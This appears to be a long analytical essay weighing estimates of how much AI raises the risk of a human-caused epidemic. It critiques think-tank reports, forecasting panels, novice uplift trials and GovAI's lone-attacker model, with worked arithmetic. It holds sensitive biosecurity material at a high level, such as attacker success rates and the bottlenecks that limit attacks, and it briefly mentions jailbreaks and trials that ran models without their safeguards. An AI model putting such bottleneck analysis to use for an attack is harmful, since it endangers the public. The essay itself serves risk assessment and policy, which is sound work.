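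The Belfer Center makes the comparison without giving a number. In its introduction, it describes the collapse of supply chains and markets in March 2020, then asks readers to "imagine" a biological attack by someone with minimal training. It calls this threat "closer than policymakers assume". That phrase doesn't give an estimate by itself, because its meaning depends on what policymakers assume, which the introduction doesn't specify. For example, if policymakers expect such an attack in 50 years, the phrase would also describe an attack 40 years away.

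The think tank CNAS (2024) makes the same comparison with COVID-19 more carefully. It quotes the concern of Kamala Harris, then US vice president, that AI-enabled bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. "If true", CNAS writes, such developments would expose the United States to threats "well beyond COVID-19's scope of destruction". It then considers how far the concern is warranted. Putting the condition first makes readers less likely to mistake the scale of the disaster for its likelihood.

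The choice of comparison strongly affects a reader's impression. An author who writes that AI "could" help terrorists will seem to be describing a minor problem if the next figure is the average of 0.25 deaths in RAND's historical data, and a global emergency if it is the 27 million deaths in CSIS's report. Both figures are equally real, and authors who choose different ones may still agree on how likely an attack is.

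### "Has not been shown"

Sceptics don't give a probability either. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of an attack "may remain low" even if chatbots make information easier to get, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They don't give a number for "low", and the word "may" makes their conclusion another claim about what is possible.

The review's main argument is that nobody has shown a significant increase in risk. It covers four trials of chatbots, three of which compared chatbots with the internet. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit, and Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in all three of these trials, so they are less independent of one another than three separate studies would normally be.

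Such results are less reassuring if the trials could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives substantial help, and a trial then finds no significant benefit. If the trial had only a 30% chance of detecting substantial help, that person should still put the probability at about 42%. If it had a 90% chance, they should lower the probability to about 10%. (Both calculations assume a 5% chance of a false positive.) A report could say in either case that substantial help "has not been shown."

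Peppin and colleagues write that their conclusion doesn't extend to future models and that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, so Anthropic's decision five months later to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 doesn't refute them. CSIS nevertheless objects that national security policy can't focus only on threats that have already occurred, and cites Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is a good reason to study unprecedented attacks, but it applies equally to every imaginable attack, so it can't show that an AI-assisted biological attack is probable.

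Both sides can draw on the same evidence. Peppin and colleagues find it reassuring that, by some estimates, "only 30,000 people" have the necessary skills and materials. One of their sources is the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's 2022 testimony to Congress. CSIS quotes his testimony from that year as a warning about how many people have such skills. Whether 30,000 is a small number depends on how many of them would try. If one in a million tried each year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years, but if one in 10,000 did, there would be three a year.

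Another sceptical argument is that AI-assisted attacks haven't happened. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) noted that there had been no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI, and concluded that this "prevents direct evaluation" of the threat. A lack of cases leaves the probability poorly known rather than showing that it is low. Anthropic has since reported disrupting biological misuse of its models, so the claim of no reported cases is out of date. Peppin and colleagues made the narrower claim in their review that nobody was known to have caused real-world harm with AI biological tools.

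Claims about what AI can't do are easier to test, and some soon become outdated. According to CSIS, the National Academies' 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that design tools could make simpler structures but not self-replicating pathogens. The Academies thought it "unlikely" that the available data on viruses were sufficient to train a tool that could. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, researchers had used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. They add that no published study has done this for a new human pathogen. The Academies' judgement about human pathogens may still be right, but AI is now closer to being able to design one.

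Peppin and colleagues' most useful proposal is to study the whole chain of events, from a person's intention to the release of a pathogen. Most existing trials cover only the early stages, when people gather information and make plans. Better evidence on the later stages would help settle whether the risk is low and supply some of the figures needed to estimate a probability.

### Government assessments

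Government bodies have also mostly made claims about either probability or possibility. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that chatbots did not "significantly increase" the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan stated that AI "could create new pathways" for malicious actors. The statements are compatible, since the first was about models that existed at the time and the second was about the future.

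The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by experts from many countries, combines the two approaches. It describes growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, and concludes that it is "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This conclusion applies rule-out reasoning to the whole industry. The experts could have reached it without raising their best estimate of the risk, for example if that estimate stayed at 0.1% a year while their upper limit rose from 1% to 5%.

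The review also notes that governments and researchers keep key evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face confidential to prevent misuse. It adds that the law often prohibits realistic tests. As a result, people outside government lack much of the information they need to estimate how many attacks to expect, and officials who have it may be unable to publish it.

Intelligence agencies are best placed to fill that gap because they can investigate who wants biological weapons. The US agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment came out on 18 March (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The next day, Gabbard told a House committee that the briefing gave the agencies' collective assessments, not the director's personal opinions (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Anthropic has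 cited a US intelligence assessment that hostile actors exist, but estimating the risk also requires the number of attempts and their chance of success.

### Choosing policies without a probability

The Federation of American Scientists calls many of the most serious pathways "speculative" but still recommends acting now. Participants in its meeting argued that some defences are worth having against a wide range of threats, and a few called early detection a "no-regret" investment. The argument is strong for disease surveillance, which would also help against natural outbreaks and attacks that don't involve AI.

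Even so, the label "no-regret" is too generous. The federation itself notes that naturally occurring microbes often set off false alarms in BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological agents in cities. These false alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated the response.

The argument is weaker for measures aimed only at AI, such as restricting who can use a model for biology. They do little about natural pandemics, and they can obstruct medical research. Their value depends almost entirely on how much risk AI adds, which none of these reports estimates.

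The recommendations differ considerably in how much spending and regulation they call for. CSIS wants more money for government testing and a standard AI-based system for screening DNA orders, while trying not to add to companies' burdens. The Belfer Center would also require screening of private orders and licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI its sixteenth technology priority in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* and called for investment in areas from diagnostics to model safeguards.

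A government with a limited budget would need at least a rough estimate of the risk to choose among these measures. Suppose one of them costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk that AI adds. If AI adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, the measure costs $2 million per death prevented, which is well within what rich countries pay for other safety measures. If AI adds one expected death a year, it costs $2 billion per death prevented.

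## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the kind of rough estimate that those reports leave out. According to TIME, from December 2024 to February 2025 it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain levels of skill.

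*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found its experts by inviting faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

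The panel is well qualified, but it is not a random sample of biologists. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably take the danger more seriously than most of their colleagues, so a different panel might have given a different median.

### The questions and the medians

Participants first gave a baseline probability for 2028, then considered thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities. In the scenarios that the institute charts, they supposed that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had given a particular result and estimated the 2028 risk again. For another set of questions, they supposed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus, and then that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

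Two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on the answer to a conditional question, because they both answer it under the same assumption about AI's progress.

| Condition | Experts' median for 2028 | Least expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
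| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000. The true figures must be higher, because an epidemic counts the same whether it kills 100,001 people or 100 million. Suppose nine in ten such epidemics would each kill 200,000 people and the tenth would kill ten million. The average would then be 1.18 million deaths, and a 0.3% chance would imply about 3,500 expected deaths, 85% of them from the largest epidemic.

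The experts' median estimate of the risk was higher if an AI did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus, which is odd because the second sounds much more alarming. Perhaps they thought that an AI with a top team's knowledge would also help trained people make something worse than influenza. The difference is only a quarter of a percentage point, so it could also be due to chance.

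The two safeguards remove almost nine-tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. The first requires developers to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The second requires companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders in all major economies. The resulting figure of 0.4% covers every human-caused epidemic, with or without AI, although TIME presented it as the level to which safeguards could bring the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic". The figure also depends on laws that did not exist when the institute published it. OpenAI released an open-weight model the following month, so the first safeguard was not in place either.

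### How far apart the forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. Its chart gives each expert median a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the median might move if the institute had questioned a different sample of similar experts. The interval is easy to misread as a credible interval for the risk, and it leaves out most of the disagreement among the experts. With 46 answers sorted by size, a standard method puts the ends of the interval at about the 16th and 31st, so about 15 answers fall below it and 15 above.

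In a second survey by the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question about 2028 to 77 forecasters. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more. Those two values differ by a factor of 200, while the panel's baseline and its estimate for a passed test differ by a factor of five. GovAI had six experts and five superforecasters review its estimates for lone attackers, and they too were highly uncertain.

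Because the answers are so far apart, the method of combining them matters. The median doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. The quartiles in the second survey imply an equally weighted average of at least 0.33%, and a handful of 10% answers would raise it well above that. Someone calculating expected deaths has a reason to prefer the average, because the estimates of the people who expect the most deaths then affect the result.

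Parry and colleagues also count accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as "human-caused." The 0.3% baseline is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a biological attack, let alone one that used AI.

### From a passed test to a 1.5% risk

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio's researchers helped develop and OpenAI later gave to GPT-6 Astra. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16. The expert virologists who took the test had to work without AI or help from colleagues.

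In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio announced that leading models had outperformed the virologists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. The panel's condition was harder because AI had to match the best of five teams, and the median forecast for meeting it was after 2030. To check this condition, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio also tested teams, and found that o3 met it.

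In its headline, TIME inferred from the panel's forecasts that today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely". The article compared the current risk with the risk a year earlier.

There is a respectable argument for this. A baseline is an average over the futures in which AI passes the test and those in which it doesn't, weighted by how likely each is. For a person who gave the two median answers,

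0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that AI passes by early 2026 and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. That fits a person who expected AI to pass after 2030. If q was 10%, r comes to about 0.17%. When this person learns that AI has passed, the second half of the sum drops out and the risk becomes 1.5%.

The argument assumes that the person has learned nothing else, but the forecasters would also have learned that AI passed about five years earlier than they expected. Some might conclude that AI is improving faster in general and raise their estimate above 1.5%. Others might decide that the test was easier for AI than they had thought, which would make it a weaker sign of practical ability, and keep their estimate closer to 0.3%.

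Treating two medians as the beliefs of one person can also mislead. A panel of three might have baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.5%. If the first person raises their estimate to 2% after being told that AI has passed the test, and the others don't change theirs, the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three think the test makes no difference.

Parry and colleagues ran the second survey no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after SecureBio's announcement. If the news had changed opinion as the panel predicted, the new baseline should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the question was now slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

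This isn't conclusive, because the second survey didn't repeat the first with the same people. Some of the 77 may not have known about the test, and others may have been reassured by new safeguards, such as those Anthropic added in May 2025. The institute told TIME that it planned to question its original experts again, which would be a fairer comparison. For now, the best available evidence suggests that 1.5% is not the risk forecasters assign to a world where AI has passed the test. TIME also cautioned that very rare events are especially hard to forecast.

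In the same article, Josh Rosenberg, who leads the institute, said more carefully that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase" the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The panel's forecasts support that statement better than they support the headline, though he described the increase only as possible and left out the number.

### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether an AI's skill carries over to an untrained person who uses it, which the panel had to guess. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did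 longer computing tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The 4.16-fold gain that Chan and colleagues quote from this trial is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. The novices' accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Their odds went from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to one for every four or five. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

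The trial included the Virology Capabilities Test:

| Group | Average score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models | 27.7% |

A beginner using a model that does well on this test can therefore outscore the average virologist on the same questions. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert comparison, but scored lower than them on the third, a test of molecular biology. On most of the tests, though, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' skill.

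The one exception to the benefit was a long virology task, on which novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it scored 58%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the problem. They suggest that the task therefore required reading rather than finding information, so the models had less to contribute. Refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions also make this result harder to interpret.

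The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group. A wrong answer on a test has no practical consequences, but a person in a laboratory who is sure of a wrong answer may waste weeks on it.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second trial is the laboratory study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe. The nonprofit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the details. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model part of the work of building a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Active Site arranged for some of these models to run without their biological safeguards, so refusals are unlikely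 to explain the outcome.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The p-value was 0.759, so if AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about three-quarters of the time.

In groups this size, those percentages amount to about five people against four. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it can't rule out that they doubled a small number of successes, which would matter in a large population.

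Results on smaller measures of progress were more favourable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 such measures. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest disadvantage, no effect and a large benefit.

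The laboratory trial used models of the generation that met the panel's condition, so its result weakens the link between the panel's test and the risk the panel forecast.

The two trials don't settle how dangerous the models are. Neither studied trained biologists, who could more easily use a good answer and may account for much of the risk the panel had in mind. Both also used models from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored twice as high on the virology test as the novices who had AI.

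### What forecasters did with the result

The institute's second survey had 77 forecasters, of whom 30 were superforecasters, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters, who had not yet seen the result of Active Site's trial, to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
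| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Every group's median forecast was too high, and the virologists' was the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, but the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the resampled datasets.

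The experts in the two surveys made opposite mistakes. The panel expected AI to need at least five more years to pass the test, and the later group expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than it did. Both mistakes would make sense if the experts had assumed that test scores and practical help rise together.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and moved to 0.10%. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary. The difference between 0.10% and 0.2% is also very small compared with the spread of first-round estimates.

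A fall of a third is a small response to a result that surprised most of the group, but it is reasonable if novices are only one source of the risk. The forecasters' answers to some hypothetical questions allow a rough estimate of how much of the risk comes from novices. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, 1.3% if half succeeded with AI, and 0.3% if only 5% did.

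If a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed, a fivefold rise in success multiplies the risk by 1 + 4s, and a tenfold rise multiplies it by 1 + 9s. The medians rose by factors of about 2.3 and 4.3, which make s 33% and 37% respectively. On this simple reading, the forecasters treated roughly a third of the risk as depending on what novices can do. The rest would come from accidents, governments and people who already have the skills. The share is only a rough guide because the calculation again treats medians as one person's beliefs.

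The 1.3% figure is also close to the panel's 1.25% for the case in which half of non-experts could synthesize influenza. The two surveys' results are closer on the consequences of practical skill than on what a test score means. However, test results are much easier to obtain, and new models are released with a set of them.

Forecasters expected novices to improve slowly. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The earlier panel badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test, so these figures could easily be too low.

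### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about biological catastrophes before chatbots became popular. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the answers of the 14 experts who specialized in biological risk. Their answers about genetically engineered pathogens differed widely from those of the superforecasters.

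| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Biorisk experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The gap widens as the outcome becomes more extreme. This may explain why the two groups gave similar answers in 2025, when the institute asked about a much smaller disaster only a few years away. The experts in 2025 were also different people from those in the tournament. Eight of the 14 tournament experts were graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which is the source of the last two rows. Williams warns against treating them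 as representative of the field.

Debate didn't bring the two groups' estimates of extinction risk closer together. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters had cut their estimate for engineered pathogens to about a tenth of what it had been, while the experts' estimate had risen slightly. The institute had kept the questions about extinction out of the discussions because it feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas. The forecasters in 2026 had an experimental result to react to, which may be why their estimates converged.

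The experts' answers to different questions were also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of times a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for governments and for everyone else. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, expected 0.15 such events from governments and 0.038 from others. Yet the experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 80 million people (at today's population) by 2100 at 10.25%. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. They could also have placed most of the danger after 2050, or in accidents.

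The tournament's forecasts suggest that the 2025 panel's minimum could be far below a full estimate of expected deaths. A 4% chance of losing 80 million people comes to at least 3.2 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 41,000 a year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating such risks, converts the tournament's forecasts into a yearly chance of dying of 0.0021% or 0.0385%, depending on whose forecasts it uses. For eight billion people, that is about 170,000 or 3.1 million deaths a year.

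These totals are not directly comparable with the panel's 300, because they average over most of a century in which forecasters expected biotechnology to become more powerful. Even so, the two groups' 2022 estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of about 18, while the panel's finding about AI changes the probability by a factor of five. Much of the disagreement concerns disasters hundreds of times larger than the panel's threshold.

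## GovAI's model of lone-actor epidemics

Most forecasters in those surveys gave a single probability for an epidemic. GovAI's Luca Righetti instead split the question into six numbers, which he estimated and multiplied together. His 2025 model starts with a test result and ends with a number of deaths, and it covers the steps between them more fully than any other published model. Anthropic cited the study in its February 2026 risk report.

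The model covers "lone wolf" attackers, meaning one to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts only deliberate attacks that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This leaves out governments, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, accidents and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

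The model's headline figure of 1.0% a year is conditional on an AI scenario with no safeguards, in which AI meets two conditions. First, in a randomized trial, AI must raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. Second, AI must help graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Teams using only the internet averaged about 3.5 in RAND's 2024 study. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no increase in the share of novices who completed its core tasks, so those models were far from meeting the first condition.

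### Six parameters

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table gives his values for attackers without AI help.

| Parameter | PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else | 90% interval for graduates | GovAI's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 10–40 million | High |
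| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1–4% | Low |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% | 10–70% | Medium |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | Low |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10–40% | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | High |

The group sizes have the firmest basis. Righetti started from US degree statistics, allowed for older graduates' skills going out of date, removed people without enough money, and scaled the result up to the whole world.

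To estimate the chance of success in the laboratory, he first estimated how long attackers would keep trying. He inferred from terrorism cases and forecasts that about half give up each time the effort required doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in one month would put in twelve. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Because most attackers would stop within a few months, AI can substantially raise the overall success rate only if it helps people succeed quickly.

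Righetti's sources disagreed about the success rate. An earlier assessment by 12 experts put it at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, while typical error rates in technical work suggested 13% and 0.02%. He settled on 20% for the more skilled group and 1% for the less skilled. A trial with real participants could provide data to replace the 1% estimate.

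GovAI's summary table mislabels the third parameter. It describes the parameter as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that PhDs fail far more often than graduates. But the full parameter section calls the same row a "Conditional Ops. Success Rate", and Righetti explains there that he gave PhDs a higher value because they can overcome obstacles more easily. A success rate also fits the arithmetic better. GovAI's published figure is that 89,000 people could carry out an attack. The total is about 124,000 if the percentages are the share who get through, and about 306,000 if they are the share who are stopped.

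Righetti based this success rate on analogies. About 20% of known attempts to obtain biological weapons succeeded, as did 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, but only two of 32 plots against US presidents injured their target. He then raised the rate because people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than the average plotter. The report gives three different results for graduates, with 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for both graduates and everyone else would raise the AI scenario's annual probability from about 1.1% to 2.0%.

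Righetti gets the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and rounding up. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and withheld details that could be dangerous, so outsiders can't check this figure properly.

He estimated deaths per epidemic from records of natural epidemics. Most of the methods he compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 million to 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. His "high" rating for this evidence refers to the amount of data on natural epidemics, and there is no data on deliberate ones.

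### Multiplying the values by hand

In the AI scenario, Righetti raises the laboratory success rate to 40% for PhDs, 11% for graduates and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of graduates and others who try. Multiplying the first three parameters gives the number of people who could carry out an attack, and multiplying that number by the share who try gives attacks per year.

| | PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else | Total |
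|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, without AI help | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Attacks per year, without AI help | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0081 |
| People able to attack, AI scenario | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,200 |
| Attacks per year, AI scenario | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 | 0.0568 |

In GovAI's model, one attack in five becomes an epidemic, and the average epidemic kills 2.5 million people. For the AI scenario, this gives an epidemic risk of 0.0568 × 20% = 1.14% a year, and expected deaths of 1.14% × 2.5 million = about 28,000 a year. The next table compares these products with GovAI's published results, which have 90% intervals in brackets.

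| | By hand, without AI help | Published | By hand, AI scenario | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.14% | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 4,100 | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The hand calculation gives almost the same probabilities as the published ones, but twice as many deaths. It multiplies single values, whereas Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every parameter from its range, and published the median result.

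Medians and averages differ when a distribution has a long upper tail. If deaths per epidemic follow a lognormal distribution, the type Righetti uses, with a 90% interval from 0.1 million to 10 million, the median is 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics raise the average to about 2.7 million. His point value of 2.5 million is therefore close to an average, while the simulated medians are consistent with about 1 million deaths per epidemic. Repeating the hand calculation with 1 million gives 1,600 and 11,400 deaths, much closer to the published figures.

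Expected deaths are a mean, but the published figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. If the simulated totals are also lognormal, their means are roughly 8,000 and 58,000.

GovAI also modelled a scenario in which AI helps identify more dangerous pathogens. The annual probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from Righetti's decision to raise average deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

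### How much depends on intent

The number of people able to attack rises about elevenfold in the published results, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The probability rises less because AI only doubles the success rate of PhDs, who account for most attacks when no one has AI help. In the hand calculation, they are then about 16% of the capable people but make 74% of the attacks, because Righetti considers them ten times as likely to try as graduates.

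Making the scenario's changes one at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the trial result.

| Changes, added in order | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success doubles and everyone else's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial would directly measure only the change in the second row, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Almost half comes from the last row, where Righetti reasons that more people will try if they know AI makes success more likely. That is plausible, but a test of skill can't show whether the right factor is two rather than one or ten.

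The order of the changes matters because their effects multiply. If people became twice as willing to try without becoming any more capable, the probability would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. Righetti's simulations show the same pattern. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

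The condition about attack planning doesn't change any of the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower average ability of the newly capable people, compared with those who could have succeeded without AI. A reader therefore can't tell from the model how much a score of 7 out of 9 adds to the risk.

Intent is also one of the least certain parameters. The interval for graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year. Righetti derived a rate of about 0.01 per million from past attempts to obtain biological weapons and 0.1 per million from plots to assassinate US presidents, then chose 0.03. Some forecasters' estimates were thousands of times higher, but he gave them less weight because they implied an implausible number of plots.

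The assassination figure appears to be a mistake. Righetti gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years in the main text, but calculates *one* plot per 400 million from the same data in an appendix. The appendix is right, since about 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes to roughly 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots over 14 billion person-years is one per 430 million, or about 0.0023 per million.

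The same appendix ends with an overall estimate of one in a billion per person per year, about a thirtieth of the value the model uses for graduates. This figure may come from an earlier draft, since Righetti mentions there that he was still collecting forecasts. If graduates and everyone else had that lower rate, and AI still doubled it, the risk in the hand calculation would rise from 0.12% to 0.28%. It would still more than double, but the increase would be only a sixth as large.

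Neither rate is well established, and Righetti doesn't expect further research to narrow the range much. He thinks government agencies with access to unpublished cases could make better estimates. Some specialists told him the true number of people in the United States who set out to use the poison ricin was more than 30 times the number in public records. If that were also true of epidemic weapons, a rate based on public cases would be far too low.

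### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates in March and April 2025. He chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each person gave a range for every parameter, saw what those ranges implied, and could then give a different final answer if they distrusted the model.

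| Median of final answers | Without AI help | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, all reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Annual probability, experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths, all reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Expected deaths, experts only | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to GovAI's, though somewhat lower for the AI scenario. The experts' median estimate of how many capable attackers AI would create was also lower, at 350,000 people compared with Righetti's 981,000.

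This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. With so few people, the medians can also seem inconsistent. The experts' median probability tripled in the AI scenario while their median for expected deaths rose by only 40%, but these medians may reflect different people's answers.

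### Comparison with the larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, twice GovAI's 0.15%. The two figures describe different events, so they don't show that lone attackers account for half of all the risk.

| | GovAI's model | The panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Deliberate attack by one to five people | Any human cause, including governments and accidents |
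| Minimum deaths | More than 10,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Baseline | No help from AI beyond that of about 2023 | Forecast for 2028, including whatever AI exists by then |

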